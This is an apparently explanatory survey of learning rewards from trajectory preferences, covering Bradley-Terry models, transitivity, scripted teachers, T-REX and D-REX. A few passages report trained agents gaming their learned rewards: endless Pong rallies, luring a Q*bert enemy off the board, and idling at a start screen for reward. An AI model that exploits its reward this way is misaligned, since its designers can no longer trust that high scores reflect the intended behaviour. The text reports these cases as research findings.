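# Using ranking structure and transitivity in reward learning from trajectory preferences

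## Learning a reward from comparisons of trajectories

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent on a reward inferred from human comparisons instead of one an engineer wrote by hand. A person watches two short recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network trained on hundreds or thousands of these choices can score behaviour that nobody has judged, and the agent trains to raise that score. The standard version treats every choice as a separate fact about two recordings. People's preferences usually have more structure than that, since someone who prefers recording A to B and B to C will normally prefer A to C. Several methods, all built on the same basic approach, try to use this structure to learn a better reward from fewer questions.

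### Agents, rewards and why people compare

When a simulated robot arm has to open a drawer, the agent is the arm's control program. At each time step, the state describes the scene (joint angles, the position of the gripper, how far the drawer is open), and the action is a motor command. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, nowadays a neural network. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one attempt, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory, such as the second when the gripper closes on the handle. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers along a trajectory or segment. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return.

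All this presupposes a reward function, which is harder to write than it looks. A reward for keeping the gripper near the handle can teach the arm to hover there and never pull. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), experienced practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task. The five people in the control group revised their weights 50 times on average. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 20% of trials, though with only five people the standard error was equally large. Demonstrations are an alternative, but few people can demonstrate a gait for a four-legged body with a dozen joints.

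Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, cite psychological studies that point the same way: a person who gives absolute scores has to keep a scale in memory, and the scale drifts. Comparisons can work better even when the scores are exact. Christiano and colleagues also had a program supply the exact return of each segment. On simulated robots, fitting a reward model to these returns worked much worse than fitting it to comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

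### The loop

The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues set the pattern that most later work follows. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories, while a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to earn a higher return under the current reward model.
2. A program picks pairs of segments from those trajectories and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The person chooses one, calls a tie, or declines to compare them.
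3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the answers so far.

Each answer, including a tie, becomes a label, and pairs that the person could not compare are discarded. Contractors needed three to five seconds per question, so an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. Atari games took 5,500 labels and gave more mixed results. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 labels in under an hour, though nobody had written a reward for that behaviour.

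The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs of segments as it needed and asked about those on which three separately trained reward models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Either way, the program drew each pair afresh, so two labels rarely shared a segment and few further preferences could be inferred by transitivity.

That loop is online because people label behaviour from a policy that keeps changing. In the offline setting, the trajectories already exist and the agent collects no more. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual offline pipeline as fitting a reward model to labelled pairs, then running an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the unlabelled data. Some work combines the two settings. For example, *PrefO2O* (2026) carries preferences learned offline over to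 online training.

Whether learning is online or offline matters when comparing methods. Online, a label's value depends on when it is collected. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. The policy had reached situations that the early labels did not cover. Offline, the recordings are fixed, so no choice of query can add a behaviour that they lack.

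### From labels to a reward model

The labels say which segment is better, while the reward model has to produce a number for every step. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. For segments A and B of length H,

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{\exp \hat R(A)}{\exp \hat R(A)+\exp \hat R(B)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\hat R(B)-\hat R(A)\right)},\qquad \hat R(A)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat r_\psi(s_t,a_t).$$

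Here $A \succ B$ means that the person prefers A to B, and $P$ is the probability of that answer. $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ of the segment. The reward model $\hat r_\psi$ is a network with weights $\psi$, and $\hat R(A)$ is the return it gives to A. The hats distinguish estimates from the true reward. The probability depends only on the difference in returns. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings work on the same principle, and the Plackett-Luce model extends it from pairs to whole rankings.

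Training looks for the weights under which the actual answers were most probable. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss over the $N$ labelled pairs:

$$L(\psi)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(A,B,y)}\Big[\,y\log P(A\succ B)+(1-y)\log P(B\succ A)\Big].$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose the reward model gives A a probability of 0.73. Using natural logarithms, the pair contributes 0.31 to the sum if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. In the second case, training raises B's return relative to A's. A tie contributes least when the two returns are equal.

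Comparisons do not fully determine the reward. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step does not change the difference in total reward between segments of equal length. If the answers contain no noise, doubling every reward does not change them either. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore claims to recover only a reward that leads to the same preferences as the true one.

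The formula also relies on assumptions about people. It implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in returns grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer. The plain sum also gives every moment of a clip equal weight, but Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preference Transformer* that viewers respond to remarkable moments and judge later events in the light of earlier ones. Their reward model takes account of the history and weights the steps. With human labels on four maze-navigation data sets, it reached an average score of 49, against 20 for the standard reward model and 59 for the true reward. It made almost no difference on two data sets with a walking robot. The standard sum can therefore be badly wrong, depending on the task, but it remains the default. According to Muslimani and colleagues,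 most methods in the field closely follow the 2017 framework.

### Transitivity, orders and the preference graph

A preference relation is transitive if $A \succ B$ and $B \succ C$ imply $A \succ C$. Transitivity is usually extended to ties, written $A \sim B$, by requiring that anything better than A is also better than B. A complete order gives every pair a winner or a tie, while a partial order leaves some pairs undecided. For example, comparing only A with B and C with D gives a partial order, because the results don't determine how A compares with C. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) notes that if every pair has a winner or a tie and transitivity holds for every three items, then all the items fit into one ranking with ties allowed.

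Bewley and colleagues draw the labels as a directed graph, called the preference graph. Each trajectory is a point, and each label is an arrow from the worse trajectory to the better one. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs among $N$ trajectories, or 4,950 for a hundred trajectories, and people will label only a fraction of them. If arrows run from C to B and from B to A, but none joins C to A, then A is better than C by transitivity. This is an implied comparison, meaning one that nobody was asked to make. A closed loop of arrows is a contradiction, because no ranking agrees with every arrow in it.

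The Bradley-Terry model is itself transitive, and in a strong sense. Take the odds, the probability that A beats B divided by the probability that B beats A. From the formula above, these are $\exp(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))$. Differences in returns add along a chain, so the odds multiply:

$$\frac{P(A\succ C)}{P(C\succ A)}=\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}\times\frac{P(B\succ C)}{P(C\succ B)}.$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.7, the odds of each win are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Multiplying them gives odds of about 5.44 that A beats C, which is a probability of 5.44/6.44, or about 0.845. The first two probabilities therefore determine the third. One can also derive the model by requiring that odds multiply, an approach that *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces to the statistician I. J. Good in 1955. Strong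 stochastic transitivity requires the probability that A beats C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two, as it is here. The weak form only requires it to be at least one half.

Because a reward model gives each segment a number, its ranking of segments is always transitive, even if its training pairs are unrelated or contradictory. Since the model already has this property, any gain from a method that exploits transitivity has to come through the training, for instance from extra comparisons, better chosen questions or a different loss.

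A person with a consistent ranking can still give answers that contradict each other. Suppose they answer the three questions independently, with the probabilities above. The probability that they choose A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155, or about 0.076. The opposite cycle has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845, also about 0.076. Their answers therefore form a cycle about 15% of the time.

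### Scripted teachers and the two test suites

Human labels are expensive and slow to collect, and researchers want to run each method many times. Most experiments therefore replace the person with a scripted teacher, a program that answers using the task's true reward. The agent has no access to that reward, but researchers can use it afterwards to measure how good the policy is. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) builds a benchmark around six such teachers, one that answers perfectly and five that each have a single human failing or habit.

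| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the higher true return |
| Stochastic | Draws its answer from the Bradley-Terry probability |
| Mistake | Gives the oracle's answer, flipped 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines if both segments have too low a return |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the returns differ by less than a threshold |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

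The two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with correct labels and often poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. The choice of teacher matters even more for ranking methods, because their central assumption is that preferences are transitive. An oracle compares two numbers, so its strict preferences are always transitive, and an experiment with an oracle guarantees that the assumption holds for them. The equal teacher also produces ties, which are not always transitive. With a threshold of 10 and true returns of 20, 13 and 6, it calls the first two segments a tie and the last two a tie, but prefers the first to the third. In the common setting that *RIME* (2024) describes, the threshold also grows with the current policy's average return, so what counts as a tie changes during training.

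It is uncertain how well scripted labels substitute for human ones. On the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, a human label was usually between 50% and 100% as useful as a scripted one. Human labels worked better than scripted ones on a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour an upright posture. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that the performance of one of its baselines dropped sharply when scripted labels replaced human ones, and warns against treating the two as interchangeable.

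Two simulated test suites recur in this literature. Meta-World has 50 manipulation tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, and uses the success rate, the share of attempts in which the arm completes the task. The DeepMind Control Suite covers locomotion and other control problems, such as making a two-legged walker walk. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) designed nearly all the rewards in *DeepMind Control Suite* to lie between 0 and 1 per step and ran episodes of 1,000 steps, so a policy's return on those tasks falls between 0 and 1,000. This return gives partial credit for partial progress, while Meta-World's success rate counts a drawer that stops short of the success threshold as a failure.

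Results on Meta-World need some care because published comparisons have mixed two versions of its rewards. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta-World's maintainers had at some point replaced the original rewards with a second set on a very different scale. On one task, the reward for success went from about 1,200 per step to 10. A scripted teacher uses the reward to label trajectory comparisons, so its labels can differ between versions even though the task has the same name.

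## What independently sampled pairs leave unused

The standard loop draws two new segments for each question and collects one label. Hwang, Lee and colleagues, in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that each answer yields only one training comparison, unrelated to the others. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add that the labels don't record how strongly a person prefers one segment to another. Each paper proposes its own ranking method. Their objections are partly right and still apply to current work. *PrefO2O* fits a Bradley-Terry model to separately labelled pairs, and Nabail and colleagues do the same with segments drawn uniformly from whole trajectories.

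### Ten segments

In an example from Hwang and colleagues, the program draws ten segments with true returns of 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10, in that order. Suppose it asks a person to compare the first and second segments, then the third and fourth, and so on, and the person always prefers the segment with the higher return. The five labels form five arrows in the preference graph. No two arrows share a segment, so no further preferences follow by transitivity. Ten segments have 3,628,800 possible orders, and each label rules out half of those that remain, so the five labels leave 113,400.

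Nine labels on independently sampled pairs cover eighteen segments and yield nine comparisons. Feedback efficiency, the number of training comparisons (asked and implied) per label, is 1, and sample diversity, the number of distinct segments per label, is 2. A full ranking of ten segments contains 45 comparisons. At best, nine labels are enough to obtain it. This happens when each label compares a different pair of neighbours in the ranking, so that the other 36 comparisons follow by transitivity.

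Comparing 9 with 45 overstates the loss, however. An answer with two possible outcomes carries at most one bit, and identifying one order among 3,628,800 takes 21.8 bits, so no way of choosing questions can guarantee the full ranking with fewer than 22 labels. The 45 comparisons overlap so much that together they carry less than half the information that 45 unrelated answers could.

Ordinary pairwise labels can still support inferences by transitivity if the pairs share trajectories. Bewley and colleagues ask the person to compare each new trajectory with several randomly chosen earlier ones, so the labels imply some further comparisons that the person was never asked to make.

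### How a network connects separate pairs

If every segment had its own free score, pairs that share no segments would be nearly useless. Adding 100 to both scores in one pair changes none of the predicted answers, so the labels cannot place one pair above or below another. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe the same problem in language models, where N responses often come with only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast the language-model case with a chatbot leaderboard where 130 models had 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model.

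A reward model gets around the problem because it scores states and actions, and different segments contain similar ones. If a label raises the reward for a gripper closed on the drawer handle, the return of every segment with such steps rises too, whichever pair it belongs to. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward is smooth enough and training gets close enough to the minimum of the loss, the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as labels accumulate, even if no segment appears twice. But this result is about large numbers of labels, so it offers little reassurance when there are only 500.

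Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure how well a set of comparisons ties the items together. Take two candidate reward functions $f$ and $g$ from the class that the model can represent. Their connectivity degree is

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{test items}}(f-g)},$$

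where $\Delta f$ is the difference in score that $f$ gives to the two items of a pair. A low value means that two reward functions can differ widely on the items that matter and still look almost alike on the training pairs. The paper's bound on the error in score differences is proportional to $1/\lambda$.

With one free score per item, $\lambda$ depends only on the preference graph and is zero when the graph is disconnected. When the reward is linear in some features, $\lambda$ depends on how the features differ within each pair. Two pairs with no segment in common are unrelated in the graph, but they can still constrain both weights of a two-feature reward if their feature differences point in different directions.

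Pukdee and colleagues also computed connectivity for four sets of text preferences. They trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs from each set and tested all four rewards on the same data. Rewards trained on HH-RLHF had larger margins between items than those trained on SHP, but HH-RLHF had about a fifth of SHP's connectivity, and its rewards reached 74.0% accuracy, against 78.4% for SHP's. PKU-SafeRLHF had lower connectivity than either, but its rewards reached 74.8%, so connectivity alone doesn't predict accuracy.

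### How strongly, as well as which

Second-order preference is information about how strongly someone prefers one trajectory to another, not only which one they prefer. An oracle gives the same label to a pair with returns of 10 and 9 as to a pair with returns of 10 and 1.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference strength matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one policy always produces a segment worth 8, while another produces 10 or 1 with equal probability. The second averages 5.5, so the first is better. If the bad outcome were worth 7, the second would average 8.5 and be better, yet the order of the three segments would be the same. Strength also helps the model generalise. If a person strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, then B must be better than C, even though the person never compared them.

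Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for language models only needs to rank responses in the right order, because it is used to identify the best one. Relying on order alone is less safe for trajectories, where rewards add up over steps. A trajectory with step rewards of 3 and 3 has a higher total than one with 5 and 0. Squaring every reward keeps the steps in the same order, but the second trajectory now has the higher total, 25 to 18.

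A reward model can learn preference strength from independent pairs if people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities. A kind of segment that wins 95% of the time then has a larger lead in reward than one that wins 73% of the time, and a network can learn this from many similar pairs. Choi and colleagues' claim that the model cannot learn strength because no segment is compared with several others is therefore too strong. Kaufmann and colleagues say more carefully that the standard method relies entirely on generalisation between comparisons to learn strength. However, perfectly consistent answers, such as an oracle's, do remove the information about strength from win rates.

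A ranked list supplies less information about preference strength than the complaint suggests. Choi and colleagues rank three segments a, b, c, with c the best, and infer that the preference for c over a is stronger than the preference for c over b. That holds for any three returns in that order. The ranking doesn't show whether b is closer to a or to c, since returns of 1, 9 and 10 produce the same ranking as returns of 1, 2 and 10. In a long list, the number of segments between two others gives a rough idea of the gap, but that number depends on which segments the program sampled.

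Ranking comparisons by strength of preference gives the reward model more information. ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' method, can use response times for this because people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. It sorts one person's comparisons from fastest to slowest, then trains the reward model so that the differences in return follow that order under a Plackett-Luce model. A dummy entry at the bottom, with a fixed difference of zero, encourages every winner to score above its loser. With a single comparison in the list, the loss is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss. On synthetic data with simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and a control with shuffled times confirmed that the improvement came from the timing. Information about preference strength is therefore useful, but here it came from a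 second measurement on each label.

### The case against implied comparisons

The main objection to adding comparisons by transitivity is that a reward model's ranking is transitive anyway, so one that agrees with the labels A over B and B over C already puts A above C. The implied comparison is also a calculation from existing labels, and nobody has watched another clip to produce it. If $D$ is the set of labels, $f(D)$ the comparisons that follow from it and $r$ the true reward, then

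$$P(r\mid D, f(D))=P(r\mid D).$$

The comparisons implied by transitivity add no new information about the person. Training on them as if they were new answers counts the same evidence repeatedly, and one mistaken label can make every comparison derived from it wrong.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge the dependence. Their bound on the gap between the loss on the training comparisons and the true expected loss includes the factor $\sqrt{(\Delta+1)/S}$, where $S$ is the number of comparisons and $\Delta$ is the largest number of other comparisons that any one comparison depends on. Implied comparisons increase both $S$ and $\Delta$, so the bound need not get tighter.

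Comparisons added by transitivity don't introduce a bias when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. In the earlier example, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.7 each. The two answers together imply A over C with probability 0.49 and C over A with probability 0.09, and otherwise imply nothing about that pair. A is therefore preferred in 0.49/0.58, or 84.5%, of the inferred comparisons, which is the same as the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats C.

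### What they change in training

An implied comparison can still affect learning because it adds a term to the loss. When A is preferred to B, the term's gradient pushes A's return up and B's return down with equal strength, $1-P(A\succ B)$. This push is large when the model is unsure or wrong, and shrinks as the model becomes confident that A is preferred.

Suppose the model currently gives A, B and C returns of 2, 1 and 0, and the labels are A over B and B over C. Each label produces a gradient of magnitude 0.269 that raises the preferred segment's return and lowers the other's. A's return rises, C's falls, and B's stays the same because its two gradients cancel. The implied label, A over C, has a return gap of 2 and so a gradient of magnitude 0.119. Including it increases the total magnitude on A and on C to 0.388 and leaves B unchanged.

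These totals are sums over pairs. If the loss averages over pairs instead, as the standard loss does, the push on the end segments falls from 0.134 to 0.129. Either way, the pushes on the three segments keep the same proportions, so in this small case the implied comparison has the same immediate effect as changing the training step size.

The proportions also change with more segments. If a model gives every segment the same return at the start of training, each comparison pushes with strength 0.5. The total pushes on the ten segments, sorted by true return, are as follows.

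| True return | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate pairs | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Nine pairs of neighbours | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| All 45 pairs | +4.5 | +3.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 | −4.5 |

The separate pairs push the second-best segment down as hard as the worst, because it happened to be paired with the best. Although the nine pairs of neighbours determine the whole ranking, at first they move only the best and worst segments. All 45 pairs contain the same information as those nine, but they push every segment according to its rank from the start. Training on the neighbours alone would eventually produce the right order, but the implied comparisons let gradient descent reach it more directly.

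This calculation treats each predicted return as a separate parameter, but a network's predictions for similar segments change together. Independent pairs benefit from this because the average update across many similar segments also reflects their rank: a segment better than 90% of the others wins 90% of its random pairings. Independent pairs therefore give a noisier version of the signal from a ranking, but cover a wider variety of segments.

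### When preferences do not fit the model

So far the Bradley-Terry model has been correct, or the person perfectly consistent. Pukdee and colleagues prove what the fit recovers in general. Let $p^*(A\succ B)$ be the actual probability that people choose A over B, and $P_R(A\succ B)$ the probability under a reward model $R$. The expected loss is then

$$L(R)=c+Z\;\mathbb{E}_{\{A,B\}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(A\succ B)\,\big\|\,P_R(A\succ B)\big)\Big].$$

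KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two probabilities agree. The average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data, and $c$ and $Z$ do not depend on the reward model. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the actual preferences under this weighting. If a Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly and the network can represent it, training recovers the right probability for every pair that occurs in the data.

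Pukdee and colleagues tested the other case on 16 synthetic items. They started from Bradley-Terry probabilities and added small three-way cycles, balanced so that the closest Bradley-Terry model stayed the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned reward, measured against that closest model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. It fell about as far without the cycles. But the average error in the predicted probabilities levelled off at 6.6 percentage points with cycles and 2.8 without. More data cannot help a scalar reward represent a cycle, which matters to the extent that people's preferences contain cycles.

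Because the fit weights pairs by frequency, it matters whether a comparison is collected or implied. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time. No Bradley-Terry model fits all three figures. If the data contain the three pairs equally often, the closest model puts A over C at about 70% and lowers the other two to about 60%. If the program asks only about the neighbouring pairs, the fit gives 84.5% for A over C. Adding the implied comparisons doesn't change that figure, because they favour A in 84.5% of cases whatever people actually think of A and C. They reflect only the Bradley-Terry assumption, even though they appear in the training set as evidence about A and C.

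### Where a gain could come from

If a method that uses rankings beats one that uses independent pairs, one possible reason is how the loss is weighted. The implied comparisons add no new information, but their extra loss terms change how much each segment influences training. An experiment can isolate this effect by training twice on the same labels, with and without the implied comparisons, and tuning the learning rate separately for each run.

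Ranking methods also use the same segment in more than one comparison. The segment worth 9 loses to the one worth 10, but it can then beat the one worth 8. That second result is a new answer from the person, so the no-new-information objection doesn't apply to it. However, the same number of labels now covers fewer distinct segments. Training only on the comparisons people answered, without the implied ones, would show whether the repetition is worth the loss of variety.

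The choice of question is another possible source. If a consistent person prefers the segment worth 10 to the one worth 8, and the one worth 8 to the one worth 1, asking them to compare 10 and 1 wastes a label. A program that tracks the ranking can skip such questions and pick ones whose answers it cannot yet predict. If the benefit comes from choosing questions this way, the program should be compared with random pairs and with other ways of choosing informative questions, such as the disagreement between reward models that Christiano and colleagues used.

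Finally, people may find the questions easier when one clip carries over from each question to the next. Nine such questions involve only ten clips, compared with eighteen for nine independent questions. Hwang and colleagues had 35 participants rate their satisfaction from one to five. Independent pairs averaged 2.20, while two methods that carry a clip over averaged 3.00 and 3.93. Participants found it convenient to compare each new clip with their favourite so far. A scripted teacher doesn't get tired, so simulated experiments that count only labels don't measure this benefit.

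## T-REX: learning from a ranked set of demonstrations

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) learns from about a dozen demonstrations that a person ranks from worst to best before training begins, and it needs no further feedback. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to fix a weakness of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to optimal, so an agent that learns from a poor player tends to play poorly too. A reward of zero everywhere also makes any demonstration optimal, but a single strict preference between two demonstrations rules that reward out. T-REX looks for a reward that explains the ranking, in the hope that an agent maximising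 it will do better than the best demonstration.

### From twelve recordings to thousands of pairs

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Rank the demonstrations from worst to best. Any method will do, and Choi and colleagues' later LiRE builds the ranking from pairwise answers.
2. Draw two demonstrations at random from the ranking.
3. Cut a segment of equal length from each, and label the one from the higher-ranked demonstration as better.
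4. Repeat this thousands of times and fit the reward model to the labelled segments, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
5. Train a policy on the learned reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Splitting a ranking into its pairs is called rank breaking, and a ranking of twelve demonstrations gives 66 pairs. The thousands of training pairs come from cutting the demonstrations into segments. A demonstration of 1,000 steps contains 951 different 50-step segments, so two demonstrations give about 904,000 pairs of segments and twelve give about 60 million. Brown and colleagues used 5,000 pairs for each simulated robot and 6,000 for most Atari games. Even if a person compared all 66 pairs of demonstrations separately, 6,000 training pairs would be about 91 per label.

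Transitivity extends the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking to all 66 pairs of recordings. Going from those 66 pairs to 6,000 segment comparisons relies on a different assumption, that a segment from a better recording is itself better, which is often false.

Suppose a robot runs well for 400 steps, earning 2 per step, then falls and earns nothing for the other 600. A second robot shuffles along for all 1,000 steps and earns 1 per step. The second has the higher return, 1,000 to 800, so it ranks higher. About 39% of the first robot's 50-step segments are better than any of the second's, yet T-REX labels all of them as worse. From these two recordings alone, the reward model would learn that running is worse than shuffling. Comparing the whole recordings would avoid this problem, because the label would match the true returns.

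T-REX depends on the other recordings to correct such mistakes. If running is more common in higher-ranked recordings, segments that show running will be preferred often enough for the model to reward it. The model therefore learns to reward whatever is more common in better recordings, which can include things that accompany good performance without contributing to it.

For Atari, Brown and colleagues added a rule that the segment from the better game must start no earlier than the one from the worse game. This avoids comparing the end of a poor game with the opening of a good one. It also favours rewards that rise as a game goes on, which suits games where progress is visible. It wouldn't help with the two robots, because their misleading segments come at the start. On Enduro, a racing game, agents trained from short segments scored no points, and Brown and colleagues switched to 2,000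 pairs of nearly complete games with most of the frames removed.

### Beating the best demonstration

The Atari demonstrations came from partly trained agents and were ranked by true score. Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of lives from the reward model. They also ran a version in which online workers compared the demonstrations. In each case, the table gives the training run with the highest true score out of three, a choice that a user without the true reward couldn't make.

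| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of human labels | T-REX, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

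With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score on four. The Q\*bert score is weak evidence of the reward's quality, because the reward model predicted returns poorly there and the agent scored by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. On Pong, the model learned to assign higher reward to long games without a clear winner.

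The robot experiments used eight sets of 9 to 40 demonstrations and measured how far three simulated robots travelled. Agents trained with T-REX went farther than the best demonstration in seven of the eight sets. With the best HalfCheetah set, the T-REX agent travelled a distance of 143, compared with 90 for the best demonstration and 199 for an agent trained on the true reward. T-REX fell short only on the better of the two sets for Ant, a four-legged robot, where its agent travelled 7 and the best demonstration travelled 55.

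Beating the best demonstration is easier when the demonstrations are bad. Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with a 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues, which uses 4 to 7 demonstrations and 3,400 comparison labels. That method beat its best demonstration on only three of nine games, but its demonstrations were on average 38 times better than T-REX's. On the seven games both methods were tested on, T-REX had a higher final score on three and a lower one on four.

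The other baselines were two imitation methods, which cannot use a ranking. T-REX beat both on seven of the eight Atari games, so the ranking, or something else in the training procedure, helps considerably compared with using unranked demonstrations. This doesn't show that a complete ranking is better than separate pairs. Testing that would require training the same reward model on, say, 11 unrelated pairs and on the 11 comparisons that determine a ranking of twelve. Brown and colleagues report no such experiment.

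### Mistakes in the ranking

To test the effect of mistakes, Brown and colleagues took the nine worst demonstrations of Hopper, a one-legged robot, and repeatedly swapped neighbours in the true ranking. T-REX performed fairly well until about 15% of the 36 pairs were in the wrong order. This noise is mild, because each swap reverses only one pair and the first swaps affect demonstrations that are next to each other in the true ranking. A person who occasionally confuses the best demonstration with the worst would do more damage.

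The human labels in the table are a harder test. Workers gave six answers for each of the 66 pairs, and T-REX trained on the majority answer, leaving out pairs with no majority or a majority of "not sure". It still beat the best demonstration on five games, including Beam Rider, where only 63% of the labels were right. This version didn't build a ranking. It used 54 to 59 separate majority answers per game, which could contradict each other. Transitivity therefore played no part in the success with human labels, which is evidence for cutting many segments from a few well-compared recordings.

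Brown and colleagues also ranked the robot demonstrations by when the learning agent produced them, assuming that later attempts are better. T-REX again beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight sets, this time without any labels.

### D-REX: a ranking without a person

Ranking by time works only if someone has recorded an agent learning. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which creates a ranking from unranked demonstrations. D-REX trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions, then runs it at several noise levels. At a level of 0.25, the agent takes a random action a quarter of the time. Trajectories with less noise rank higher, and T-REX learns a reward function from this ranking. For Atari, five noise levels with 20 trajectories each gave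 4,000 ranked pairs, from which 40,000 pairs of segments were taken.

This works if the copied policy is clearly better than random and gets steadily worse with more noise. Average performance fell almost steadily on the two robots and seven Atari games Brown and colleagues tested. For the robots, they discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because the ordering of such pairs was unreliable. The Atari version also needed some human knowledge, in the form of extra recordings of an agent doing nothing, which were ranked last. Without these recordings, some agents stayed at the start screen and collected small rewards.

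D-REX beat the best demonstration on all nine tasks except Pong, again taking the best of three runs. On HalfCheetah, the return rose from 188 to 973.

Some of the Atari gain comes simply from rewarding survival. Both T-REX and D-REX squash the learned reward into the range from 0 to 1 before training the policy, so every extra step of survival earns some reward. To measure this effect, Brown and colleagues trained agents on a constant reward of 1 per step instead of a learned one. These agents beat the best demonstration on three of the seven games. D-REX did better than the constant reward on six of the seven, and on Enduro and Seaquest the constant reward was useless because an agent can survive there by doing nothing. But on Beam Rider the constant reward scored 5,584, well above the 3,336 that T-REX had achieved with a true ranking in the earlier paper.

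### Do rankings make the reward less ambiguous?

Brown and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for rankings. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, $r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. If $\Phi_A$ is the discounted total of the features along trajectory A, its return is $w\cdot\Phi_A$, and a preference for A over B requires

$$w\cdot(\Phi_A-\Phi_B)>0.$$

Each preference cuts the space of possible weights in two and discards one side. The ambiguity of the reward is the volume that remains.

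Suppose an expert chooses the best of three actions, and the second best is far better than the worst. The expert's choice is optimal under a reward of 1 for the best action and 0 for the other two. But if the best action later stops working, an agent with this reward has no reason to prefer the second best to the worst. A full ranking would show which of the two is better. More generally, a ranking of all policies includes every constraint on the reward that comes from knowing the best policy, and adds others, so it leaves the reward no more ambiguous.

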